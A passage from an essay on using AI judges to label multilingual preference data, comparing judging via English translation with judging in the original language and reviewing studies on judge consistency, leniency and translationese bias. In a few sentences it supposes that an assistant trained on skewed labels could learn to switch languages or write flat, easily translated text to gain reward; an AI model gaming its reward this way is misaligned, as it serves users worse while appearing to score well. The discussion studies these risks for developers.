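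A uniform rise in the Spanish grades wouldn't change the labels on pairs written entirely in Spanish. But when one answer is in Spanish and the other in English, an English rubric might give the English answer the higher score for matching the rubric's wording, and training would then teach the assistant to reply to Spanish users in English. The developer can guard against this by removing mixed pairs or by adding a principle that favours the user's language.

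### Drafting principles for several languages

English principles with English instructions are a reasonable default when the responses stay in their original language. Judges usually agree more when using them, and in the one comparison with reference scores, they did better on familiar material. But the advantage is modest, and a developer with good reasons to write in Korean loses little if the rules are phrased affirmatively.

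Rewriting a negative rule affirmatively takes care, because the new wording can change what the rule requires. The invented draft "Do not choose a response that shares a person's details without that person's consent" has the same double negative as the Korean items. An obvious rewrite is "Choose the response that asks for consent before sharing a person's details". But a response that shares nothing satisfies the draft and has no reason to ask for consent, so the rewrite may count against it. In the wallet pair, neither response asks the neighbour anything, so the rewrite gives the judge no basis for choosing between them.

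A better version is "Choose the response that keeps a person's details private", used only for prompts in which the person has not agreed to share them. The delivery response then wins, as it should. This moves the consent condition from the principle to the selection of prompts, so someone, or another model, must sort the prompts correctly. But the sorting happens once per prompt and is easy to inspect. Turning the condition into an exception would probably achieve less, because the exception wordings in Han and Kim's study did about as badly as the conditional ones.

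If a principle needs its negation or condition, the developer can copy the study's design on a small scale by writing a second version with the same meaning and comparing the labels. For the consent principle, this means taking 100 Spanish pairs in which the person has not consented and judging them under the draft and the better rewrite, with each version in both English and Spanish. Judging every pair in both response orders brings the total to 800 calls. Repeating some identical calls also helps, because the least stable judge in the Korean study often gave different answers to the same call.

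The pattern of flips helps locate the fault. If only the Spanish draft favours the photo response and the other three versions favour the delivery response, the judge is probably inverting the Spanish draft. If both Spanish versions disagree with both English ones, a bad translation or a real difference in meaning is more likely, and a Spanish speaker should read the pair.

The principle should also settle the cases where judges are likely to guess. If implied consent counts, the principle should state this, because the judges in the Korean study differed widely in how they handled hints. "Choose the response that least invades privacy" may need the same attention. It contains no negation, but the judge has to rank two responses by how little they invade privacy, and none of the 12 Korean criteria requires that kind of ranking.

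Finally, the developer could give the judge each principle in both languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* suggests that bilingual rubrics might make verdicts more stable. A second version might clarify a sentence that the judge would otherwise misread, but slight differences between the two versions could also create a conflict. The developer could use the same 100 pairs to test whether adding the second version helps.

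## How translating the responses changes the label

In pivot judging, even a judge that never errs in English will mislabel the original pair if the translation changes which response is better. Many translation errors don't change that. The better response can remain better even when the translation is clumsy throughout, but one wrong word in an otherwise excellent translation can reverse the label.

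### What translation does to a pair

Suppose the man who found his neighbour's wallet wants to post a photo of it. One response is "No deje de pedirle permiso antes de publicar la foto", which means "Be sure to ask her permission before you post the photo." The other is "Publique la foto, pero tape el nombre", which means "Post the photo, but cover the name." The first response should win under the privacy principle. But a system that mistranslates the idiom "no deje de" could produce "Do not ask her permission before you post the photo", and the second response would then win. Most current systems translate this idiom correctly. They are more likely to mistranslate a rare idiom in a language with little training text.

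Translation sometimes removes the difference between the responses. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models, by translating English preference pairs into 23 languages. They removed pairs that only work in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon". Translating into English can cause the same problem. If a Spanish user asks for two rhymes for "luna", then "cuna, fortuna" is right and "sol, estrella" is wrong. In English the answers become "cradle, fortune" and "sun, star", and neither rhymes with "moon". The judge has to guess, and could choose the wrong answer most of the time because "sun, star" is more closely related to the moon.

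Translators also repair bad writing. The translation prompt in *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asks for text that is "natural for native speakers with correct grammar and proper word choices." This makes sense for producing readable documents, but it is risky for judging. The response "La vecina estan preocupado, usted debe la llamar" has three grammatical errors, yet it would probably reach the judge as "Your neighbour is worried, so you should call her." If the other response gives the same advice in correct Spanish, the judge can't see why that response is better. Asking for a literal translation helps only a little, because English can't show that an adjective has the wrong gender. The problem is worst in the languages the assistant writes badly, where it most needs the feedback.

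Pivot judging also hides the original language of an answer, so the judge can't follow an instruction to check it, like the one in Gureja and colleagues' judge prompt. The language detector at the start of the pipeline will catch a reply that is entirely in the wrong language, but it may still assign the code for Spanish to one that starts in Spanish and drifts into Portuguese. Running the detector on each sentence before translation would catch more of these mixed-language replies.

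Finally, translation can damage one response more than the other. Chen and colleagues argue that translation affects pairwise labels less than scores, because a small change in tone doesn't matter as long as the better text still ranks higher. To test this, they translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish. They then had GPT-4o judge the educational value of each text or pair 20 times. Its pairwise preferences barely changed with the language, while its scores on a 10-point scale varied noticeably, especially between 3 and 6.

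The argument holds when translation lowers both scores about equally. But suppose two responses deserve scores of 4.0 and 3.5. If translation lowers the better one's score by 0.8 points and the other's by 0.1, they end up at 3.2 and 3.4, and the label is wrong. This is likely when one response is plain and the other idiomatic. "Llámela por teléfono" translates safely as "Phone her", but "Échele un grito desde la puerta", a colloquial way to say "Give her a shout from the door", might become "Throw a scream at her from the door." An assistant trained on such labels could learn to write flat Spanish that translates easily.

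### The break-even point

Pivot judging is still worthwhile if the judge's greater accuracy in English outweighs the errors introduced by translation. Let a be the judge's accuracy in English, b its accuracy in the original language, and t the share of pairs whose ranking the translation reverses. Assume for now that the judge is equally accurate on reversed and unreversed pairs.

The pivot label is right in two cases. Either the translation keeps the ranking and the judge reads it correctly, or the translation reverses the ranking and the judge makes a mistake that reverses it back:

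pivot accuracy = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t = a − t(2a − 1)

For any judge better than chance in English, this is higher than b only if

t < (a − b) / (2a − 1)

If translation erases the difference instead, and the judge picks at random, it still gets half of those pairs right. With e as the share of erased pairs, pivot accuracy is a(1 − e) + 0.5e, and pivot judging wins only if

e < (a − b) / (a − 0.5)

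This limit is exactly twice the other one. When both kinds of damage occur, the developer can add half the erased share to the reversed share and compare the total with the limit for reversals. Here are the limits for two judges:

| | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in the original | Limit if translation reverses pairs | Limit if translation erases differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 78.8% | 72.8% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
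| Stronger judge | 90.5% | 87.8% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The better the judge is in other languages, the less translation error the developer can tolerate. The limit falls from 10.4 per cent with the weaker judge to 3.3 per cent with the stronger one, mostly because the stronger judge has a smaller accuracy gap between English and the original language (2.7 points, compared with 6). The rest of the drop comes from the stronger judge's higher accuracy in English. When a translation reverses which response is better, an accurate judge usually picks the wrong one. Each reversed pair therefore reduces the number of correct labels by 0.81 on average with the stronger judge and 0.58 with the weaker one.

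Measured accuracies show the same effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judges on pairs of answers to questions about images, in 25 languages. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the better answer 69.6 per cent of the time in English and 62.0 per cent in Kazakh, so its limit for reversals is 19.4 per cent. GPT-5 did so 81.7 per cent of the time in English and 80.6 per cent in Kazakh, so its limit is only 1.7 per cent. These limits are rough because the Kazakh answers were machine-translated from English, and the judges might do better or worse on answers originally written in Kazakh.

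Pivot judging may barely improve the accuracy of newer judges. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), judges decided whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Averaged over 22 other languages, GPT-6.1 repeated its English verdict 97.8 per cent of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 85.7 per cent. Because GPT-6.1 changed only 2.2 per cent of its verdicts, it can't be more than 2.2 points more accurate in English. It was right about 96 per cent of the time, so pivot judging could help it only if translation reversed the correct verdict on fewer than about 2.4 per cent of the items, and that limit assumes nearly every changed verdict was a mistake outside English. Choosing between two responses under a principle is less clear-cut, so the accuracy gap between English and other languages may be larger there.

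### When translation errors and judge errors go together

The assumption that reversals and judge errors are independent often fails. Let c be the share of reversed pairs in which the judge picks the response that the English text favours. The limit for reversals then becomes (a − b) / (2c − 1).

Translation most easily reverses pairs in which the two responses are almost equally good, and the judge is also less accurate on these pairs. If c is 0.60, the weaker judge's limit rises from 10.4 to 30 per cent, because its own mistakes undo many of the reversals. Misreading an idiom like "no deje de" makes the worse response look much better, so the judge will nearly always prefer it. With c at 0.95, the limit falls to 6.7 per cent. A developer can therefore tolerate fewer reversals if they come from blatant translation errors than if they come from small changes to closely matched pairs.

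The two routes can also produce errors on the same pairs. If the same model translates and judges, an idiom it doesn't understand will mislead it whether it judges the translation or the original. An accuracy figure from an easier dataset wouldn't reflect this. The developer should measure both routes on the same pairs, separately for each language. The English accuracy should come from translated text, because a judge may do worse on translated English than on English that people wrote, even when translation hasn't changed which response is better.

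### Human rights answers judged both ways

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used pivot judging in eight languages and checked it against judging in the original language. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 English scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In one, a government makes hurricane survivors in its shelters wear electronic wristbands that track their movements. The researchers used the Googletrans package to translate the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, for a total of 1,152 including the English ones.

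Eleven models each wrote five one-paragraph answers about each scenario. The researchers translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). A score of 2 meant rejection under certain conditions, and 4 meant endorsement under certain conditions.

Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The translations could explain such a gap, but the judge's ability to read Hindi can't, because it read everything in English.

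Samway and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, score the answers both in English translation and in the original language, using the same rubric. The two score distributions were close for most combinations of language and model. The exception was Zulu, where judging in English moved the average towards endorsement and produced more extreme scores. Samway and colleagues suggest that translation from Zulu may have lost information.

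That is plausible. If a Zulu answer accepts the wristbands "only while the emergency lasts" and the translation drops the condition, a 4 becomes a 5. But Gemma may also be poor at Zulu and give moderate scores when it is unsure, in which case the English scores would be better. Or the models may have written vague, broken Zulu that the translator turned into firm English. All three explanations would make the English scores more extreme, and the check can't distinguish between them because it has no reference scores from Zulu speakers. Two graduate students scored 100 answers, and GPT-4.1 agreed exactly with one on 80 per cent and with the other on 62 per cent, but Samway and colleagues don't describe either student as a Zulu speaker.

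The close match in the other languages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the check compares distributions of scores, not individual labels. Suppose 100 Hindi answers get fifty 2s and fifty 4s both in the original and in translation. The two scores could still differ for every answer. That would hardly matter for a study of average endorsement, but it would make the labels unreliable for training. The check also used Gemma, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1, which produced the main results, would have scored the originals.

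### Translating there and back

Samway and colleagues also tested their translations of the scenarios by back-translation. They translated each scenario back into English, then used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar the result was to the original. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Language | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
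| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 |
| Romanian | 0.942 | 0.814 |
| Hindi | 0.938 | 0.771 |
| Arabic | 0.935 | 0.599 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 |

One Russian scenario has a very low similarity score of 0.144, which is hidden by the averages, even though its back-translation must have kept most of the original's words. The lowest word overlap for any Russian scenario was 0.656, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. The back-translation may contain a serious error in a few important words, or the similarity score may be wrong. Someone has to read the back-translation to find out which.

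High scores can mislead too, because an error on the way out can cancel on the way back. The hurricane scenario describes areas left "without power", meaning electricity. The published Chinese version uses 权力, which means power in the sense of authority. It also translates the "order" of the shelter as 命令, a command. Translating these words back into English is likely to give "power" and "order" again, so the English text looks intact while a Chinese reader learns that the storm removed the authorities. A model might well endorse tighter government control in that situation. (One scenario can't explain the pattern across 144, of course.)

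The same thing can happen to the responses in pivot judging. If the translator mistakes the neighbour's card for the user's and writes "your identity card", the back-translation will probably still be "su carné", which can refer to either person's card. The check then gives a perfect score to a translation that changes whose privacy is lost. It can also flag a correct English translation because of an error in the back-translation.

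These scores cover the scenarios, which were translated from English into other languages. The judge read the models' answers, which were translated into English, and Samway and colleagues report no similarity scores for those. For pivot judging, the developer should back-translate the responses and have a speaker read the low-scoring pairs first. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* lists audits of translation quality among five checks that every multilingual study should report. For preference labels, the speaker should also say whether the better response is still better in English, because a general quality rating would miss a case like the neighbour's card.

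### How much the translator matters

In 2024, Gureja and colleagues measured how translation quality affects the accuracy of reward models and judges. They translated their pairs of English responses once with Google Translate and once with NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta that they considered weaker. Ten reward models and judges then chose between the translated responses, and their accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher on the Google versions. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models have since beaten the original results on this benchmark.

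The newer test by Laskar and colleagues found a larger effect. They translated their pairs with three Gemini models of decreasing quality. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8 per cent with the best translator to 64.4 and then 58.1 per cent. The three translators scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.79 on a standard automatic measure of similarity to the English, so a drop of only 0.03 accompanied a 4.4-point loss in accuracy. If the best translations were flawless, that loss would correspond, by the formula above, to about 12 per cent of pairs reversed or 23 per cent erased. Either figure exceeds the limit for the weaker judge in the table.

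The Qwen3-VL judges kept the same order with all three translators, which reassured Laskar and colleagues that their benchmark still ranks judges properly. This is less reassuring for a developer who needs labels, because the best judge also got worse.

Both tests translate out of English and have the judge read the translation, so their results combine damage from translation with the judge's difficulty reading the other language. Pivot judging translates into English, which translation systems may do better. I expect smaller losses there, but these tests can't confirm it.

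Chen and colleagues tested how the translator affects training labels. Their raters learn from labelled pairs of documents to pick good web text for training a language model. They trained one rater on translations by GPT-4o and another on translations by the weaker Qwen 3-8B, then had both score 10,000 documents per language. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of how often two rankings put a pair in the same order) of 0.90 in German and 0.86 in Arabic. Ignoring ties, the raters ordered about 5 per cent of German document pairs and 7 per cent of Arabic ones differently, though many of those pairs were probably close in quality.

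The same paper also compared two sources of labels for text in 17 languages. One set came from translating pairs of documents into English and scoring the translations. The other came from GPT-4o, which judged the pairs in their original languages with an English prompt (mixed judging). Language models trained on text selected using the translated labels averaged 50.0 per cent on 11 tests, compared with 49.2 per cent for the original-language labels. This is rare evidence from actual training, and it mildly favours translation. But the translated labels pooled several raters while the original-language labels came from GPT-4o alone, so the language of judging may not be the cause of the difference. The labels also concern the educational value of documents, and judging that depends less on tone than applying a principle about respect does.

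The most useful number for the break-even formula would be the share of pairs that translation reverses. Gureja and colleagues came close to measuring it when they asked native speakers to choose between translated responses. After the researchers had filtered and corrected the data, the speakers agreed with the original English labels on 94.2 per cent of pairs in Hindi, 95.3 per cent in Indonesian and 98.0 per cent in Spanish. If every remaining disagreement were a reversal, the shares would be 5.8, 4.7 and 2.0 per cent. All three would be within the weaker judge's limit in the table, but only the Spanish share would be within the stronger judge's limit of 3.3 per cent.

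These shares could be too high or too low. Some disagreements must be ordinary differences of opinion, which would make the true share of reversals lower. But the researchers had removed pairs that were hard to translate and had discussed disagreements with the speakers. A developer's raw data would get neither treatment, so the share there could be higher. Before the corrections, the speakers disagreed with 13 to 20 per cent of the labels, mostly because they had preferred a helpful but harmful answer where the correct answer under the benchmark was a refusal.

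## How judging in the original language changes the label

Leaving the responses in Spanish avoids translation errors, but the label then depends on how well the judge reads Spanish. Researchers usually test this by giving a judge the same content in several languages and checking whether its verdict changes.

### One answer, many languages

Fu and Liu did this with five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B. The judges read correct answers from five datasets, which covered reading questions, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, but the 50 kappas in their main results average 0.21 (0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the grades).

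Because the right verdict here is always "correct", flips are easier to interpret than kappa. If a judge marks a share p of the answers correct, two languages picked at random get different verdicts on the same answer with probability

2p(1 − p) × (1 − kappa)

The first part is how often the verdicts would differ by chance, and kappa is the fraction of those differences that the judge avoids. Here is the formula applied to four of Fu and Liu's results:

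| Judge and task | Answers marked correct | Fleiss' kappa | Differing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 42% |

GPT-4o's kappa on summaries is the highest in the study, yet its verdicts still differ between two languages on a fifth of them. Across all 25 combinations of judge and task, verdicts differ on an average of 22 per cent of items. These models are old, though, and GPT-6.1 was far more consistent in the newer test by Liu, Fan and Fu.

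Judges agreed with their own English verdicts more often in European languages. On the reading questions, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics in Telugu, it fell to 0.002 for one judge, whose English and Telugu verdicts therefore matched barely more often than chance would predict. Fu and Liu advise caution with judges in all low-resource languages, which, like Telugu, have little text available for training models.

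They also conclude that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. The evidence on size is mixed. Qwen-2.5 showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but the largest Aya model did better than the smaller ones, though only slightly on translation.

The conclusion about multilingual training depends on Aya, which its developers trained for many languages and which didn't stand out on kappa. But Aya had the fewest differing verdicts of the five judges on dialogue (14 per cent) and summaries (12 per cent), and the second most on mathematics (40 per cent). Leniency may partly explain the low rates, since a judge that approves nearly everything will rarely change its verdict. Fu and Liu also didn't compare Aya with the same model before its multilingual training, so their results can't show what effect the training had.

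To make the labels more consistent, Fu and Liu take a majority vote among the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote had a higher kappa than the least consistent of the three in eight of ten settings. On the correct-or-incorrect reading questions, for example, kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.32. But the vote beat the most consistent of the three in only two settings. Voting is therefore useful for developers who can't test the judges first, because it protects them from picking the least consistent one. If they can test the judges, they will usually get more consistent labels from the best one, while running one model instead of three. Fu and Liu don't report the vote's accuracy.

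Asking GPT-4o to explain each grade also helped a little, raising its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation.

### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

Fu and Liu's judges saw only correct answers, so the study can't show whether a judge notices a bad answer in Telugu. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored only the worse response from each preference pair in the English benchmark RewardBench and in M-RewardBench, its translation into 22 other languages. Four of their eight evaluators were prompted judges with instructions in the language of the response, which is native judging. The other four were reward models, which read the prompt and response without instructions.

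The same responses got different scores in different languages. The prompted judges' average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest. Their scores were higher for languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

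"Lower-resource" is relative here, because Zhou and colleagues class all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource. The study contains nothing on Swahili or Telugu.

If all Hindi scores rise equally, the labels on Hindi pairs stay the same, but more Hindi responses pass when a developer keeps every response above one fixed score. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the median score and counted how many responses passed in each language. On the harder chat items, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates reached 43 percentage points, apparently averaged over the four reward models.

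In one of their examples, the prompt is "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranks the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, so the preference label is right both times. But it scores the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so any threshold between those scores would reject that response in English and keep it in Ukrainian.

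Across the safety items, this model accepted 23 per cent of the English responses and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. (The single example may not fit the threshold behind those figures. The model's median safety score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, which suggests a threshold low enough to accept both versions.)

In Zhou and colleagues' results, only one of the eight evaluators chose the better response more than 90 per cent of the time, averaged over languages on the ordinary chat and safety items. The others ranged from 80.0 to 88.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless say that the evaluators exceed 90 per cent, and that the usual accuracy test therefore does not reveal the problem. Accuracy also varies by language for some evaluators. Skywork-LLaMA-8B chose the better chat response 99 per cent of the time in English, 83 per cent in Hindi and 74 per cent in Hebrew. Pairwise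 judging is therefore safer than a shared threshold, but it still produces more wrong labels in some languages.

Comparing responses in different languages adds a further risk, because a Hindi response scores nearly half a point higher than the same response in English. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an assistant might learn to switch languages for a higher reward, but they didn't train one to test this.

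### Uncertainty and missed flaws

Judges give higher scores in languages they read less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has a weaker sense of what good text looks like in such a language and so holds the response to a lower standard.

To test this, they measured how surprising each response was to the model underlying each reward model. A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability and adding them up gives the response's total surprise:

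surprise = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

For one of the models, the average was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English for the same content. Languages with higher surprise also got higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues pooled the four reward models, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for the individual models. Other measures of uncertainty, such as how much a prompted judge's explanations varied over five attempts, gave similar results.

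Surprise doesn't fully explain the scores, however. After accounting for surprise, knowing the language still improved the prediction of a score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task. If uncertainty raised scores directly, more surprising responses within a single language should also score higher. They did on reasoning and safety items, but on chat items three of the four reward models tended to give them lower scores. This second test is hard to interpret because total surprise increases with the number of tokens, so within one language it may mostly reflect length.

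A simpler explanation, which Zhou and colleagues don't test, is that judges may miss more flaws in some languages than in others. The researchers scored only the worse responses, because the better ones often get top marks, which would hide differences between languages. A judge that misses a flaw in a bad Hindi response will score it too high, even without scoring Hindi responses higher in general. The lower accuracy in Hindi and Hebrew fits this explanation. The spread of the reward models' scores fits too, since it was widest in English and among the narrowest in Hindi, as expected if the models distinguish less finely between Hindi responses.

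A judge that is generous to both responses raises both scores and keeps the preference label, but a judge that misses flaws raises only the worse response's score and may reverse the label. Scoring the better responses as well would help to tell these two explanations apart.

Translation quality matters too. Gureja and colleagues translated M-RewardBench with Google Translate and had people check and filter the results, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as professionally translated by people "rather than machine translated". So the responses may not be equally bad in every language. If the machine translation of a harmful answer is vaguer than the English, a higher score may be correct. That could explain some of the shift, but probably not a difference as large as the one between English and Ukrainian safety responses.

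Zhou and colleagues test a score correction for each language, but they don't test translation as a remedy. Translating every response into English would put them all on one scale, but that scale would be the judge's strictest, and translation would add errors that the break-even formula has to count. A developer could test translation with little effort by translating the 22 sets back into English and checking whether the gaps between their average scores shrink.

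Gureja and colleagues' results give one reason to prefer prompted judges for labels in the original language. Prompted judges' accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent from English to the translated pairs, while the accuracy of both kinds of trained reward model tested fell by more than 8 per cent. Most of the changed preferences were on open-ended chat, with fewer on reasoning and safety, where the right answer is more clear-cut. As with chat, the right answer is less clear-cut for many principles in a constitution, such as those about respect or politeness.

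### English pairs in Chinese

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* tests the kind of choice AI feedback requires, using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which one objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated every pair into Chinese and also rewrote it in a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared the responses in both orders. The accuracies below count a tie as half right, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's stricter accuracies, which count ties as wrong.

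| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 7% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 Mini is the weaker judge in the break-even table above, and DeepSeek is the stronger. For all four judges, moving to Chinese made roughly two correct labels wrong for every wrong label it corrected. Comparing only accuracies would miss most of these changes. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but about one in nine of its labels changed. The mixed-language versions changed a similar share of labels, from 10.7 to 12.9 per cent.

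Swapping the order of the two responses in English changed 12.1 per cent of verdicts on average, about as many as presenting the pair in Chinese did. The paper doesn't report repeating identical requests, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls. Order mattered more outside English, where swapping the responses changed 14.9 per cent of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1 per cent in the mixed-language version. If the developer discards pairs whose verdict depends on the order, the training data will lose more pairs in those versions than in English.

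Translation errors could also have caused flips, since no bilingual person checked the translations. LLMBar includes many pairs in which the worse response looks good but breaks a small constraint, and a translator can easily obscure such a detail. Removing 19 items that an automatic check had flagged lowered the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1 and 13.8 per cent.

DeepSeek's results give a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost to translation. If DeepSeek reads Chinese and English equally well and translation caused its entire loss of 2.7 points, the formula for pivot accuracy implies that translation reversed about 3.3 per cent of the pairs. That would lower GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by only 1.9 points. GPT-4.1 Mini actually lost 6.0, so about 4 points would come from its own difficulty with Chinese. The estimate would change if DeepSeek were better in Chinese than in English, or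 if the translations obscured details that only weaker judges need.

The judges did not simply favour English. In a separate test, they compared the better English response with its own Chinese translation, with ties allowed. They declared a tie in 82.3 to 97.5 per cent of cases, and when they chose a winner, they more often chose the Chinese version. Claude Haiku had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese 15.0 per cent of the time and English 2.6 per cent. Telling a judge not to favour English would therefore be unlikely to stop the flips, and the prompts already included an instruction not to favour any language.

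### A preference for translated wording

All the tests above use parallel content, and nearly all parallel text is translated. If a judge gives the same verdict in English and Chinese, this shows only that it is stable on translated Chinese. Prompts from native speakers contain idioms, slang and local references that prompts translated from English don't.

Judges react to the difference between natural wording and translationese, the wording typical of translated text. For example, "Usted puede llevar la cartera a ella" follows the English "You can take the wallet to her" word by word, but a Spanish speaker would more naturally write "Puede llevarle la cartera", which means the same thing. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour translationese.

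Zhang and colleagues took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a set of reading questions, with ten languages each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. They made a second version of every human-written text by back-translation. The judge compared the two versions in both orders, and they kept only the cases where it chose the same text both times. Their bias score is the share of these cases where the judge chose the back-translation. For GPT-4o, the score was very low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

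A judge prefers machine text overall only if its score is above 0.5, which is what a judge with no preference would get. One Qwen3 judge that Zhang and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way scored 0.247, so it still chose the human text about three times out of four. The score is better understood as an error rate, but only if the human text really is better, which is likely after a bad back-translation and less certain after a good one. Belebele is also a parallel dataset, so most of its human text is itself translated, though by people.

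GPT-4o wrongly chose the machine version more often when the model's internal representation of that version was closer to English, and when the version was easier to predict from its English translation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn both tendencies from training data full of English and machine-translated text, but can't trace the bias to particular data.

The second pattern can be reconciled with Zhou and colleagues' finding that more surprising text received higher scores. Their strongest result compares languages with one another, while Zhang and colleagues compare two texts in the same language. Within a language, most of the reward models in Zhou and colleagues' study also gave less surprising chat responses higher scores. A judge could therefore be lenient towards Hebrew as a whole and still prefer the more predictable of two Hebrew responses, and only that preference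 would affect a label.

To correct the bias, Zhang and colleagues split the judge's internal representation of the text in two. One part feeds the verdict. The other learns to capture closeness to English and predictability, and they discard it after training. The training minimises a sum of four terms:

loss = verdict error + β × information kept for the verdict + γ × error in capturing the two patterns + λ × overlap between the two parts

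The second term makes the judge drop unnecessary details, and the last term keeps the two patterns out of the part used to reach the verdict. The weights β, γ and λ set how much each term counts.

In one comparison, the corrected judge's bias score was 0.083, against 0.247 after ordinary training. Accuracy also improved, with the 8-billion-parameter version reaching 91.4 per cent on M-RewardBench, against 88.6 for Anugraha and colleagues' judge, which was built on the same model and trained on the same data. The size of the reduction in bias is less certain, because the full method's bias score ranges from 0.031 to 0.147 across the paper's experiments. The method requires access to the judge's internals, so developers who use a commercial model through an API can't apply it.

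An assistant trained on labels from a judge with this bias may learn to write Spanish that sounds like translated English. Zhang and colleagues measure the judge and don't test such an assistant. Pivot judging would favour neither wallet sentence, because the difference disappears in English.

### Dialogues written in each language

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) avoided translation by having six models write new customer-support conversations directly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same settings for details such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language, using English instructions (mixed judging).

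Because the dialogues differ between languages, Chung and Freienthal compared model rankings instead of individual verdicts. If the judge is stable, the model that writes the most grammatical Estonian should usually also come first in Finnish. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings. For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was at least 0.70 across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. For coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, they report −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can compare grammar across these languages but not coherence.

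Their published averages don't support the claim about coherence:

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is almost the same in every column. Tau calculated from these averages is at least 0.8 for each pair of languages, so the order is as stable as it is for grammar. Chung and Freienthal may have computed their figures differently, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is poor evidence that coherence judgements are unstable across languages.

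Chung and Freienthal's results do show instability on another task, in which the judge had to work out the original settings from the finished dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4's dialogues scored 0.45 in Estonian, 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. The judge may have read the Finnish dialogues less well, or Claude may have followed the settings less closely in Finnish. They acknowledge they can't fully rule out real differences in the dialogues. Parallel translated text avoids this problem, which is why most researchers use it.

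The language of the instructions made little difference. When a native speaker translated them into Estonian, the scores changed by less than 0.05. Han and Kim found a larger effect in Korean, but they measured agreement between judges on rules with deliberately difficult wording.

Dialogues like these are closer to real AI feedback data than translated benchmarks, because the judge will read responses that a model wrote in the target language. They still aren't a substitute for text by native speakers. Three Estonians who rated 100 of the dialogues found most of them coherent but unnatural, with expressions that seemed translated from English.

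## Meaning that depends on culture

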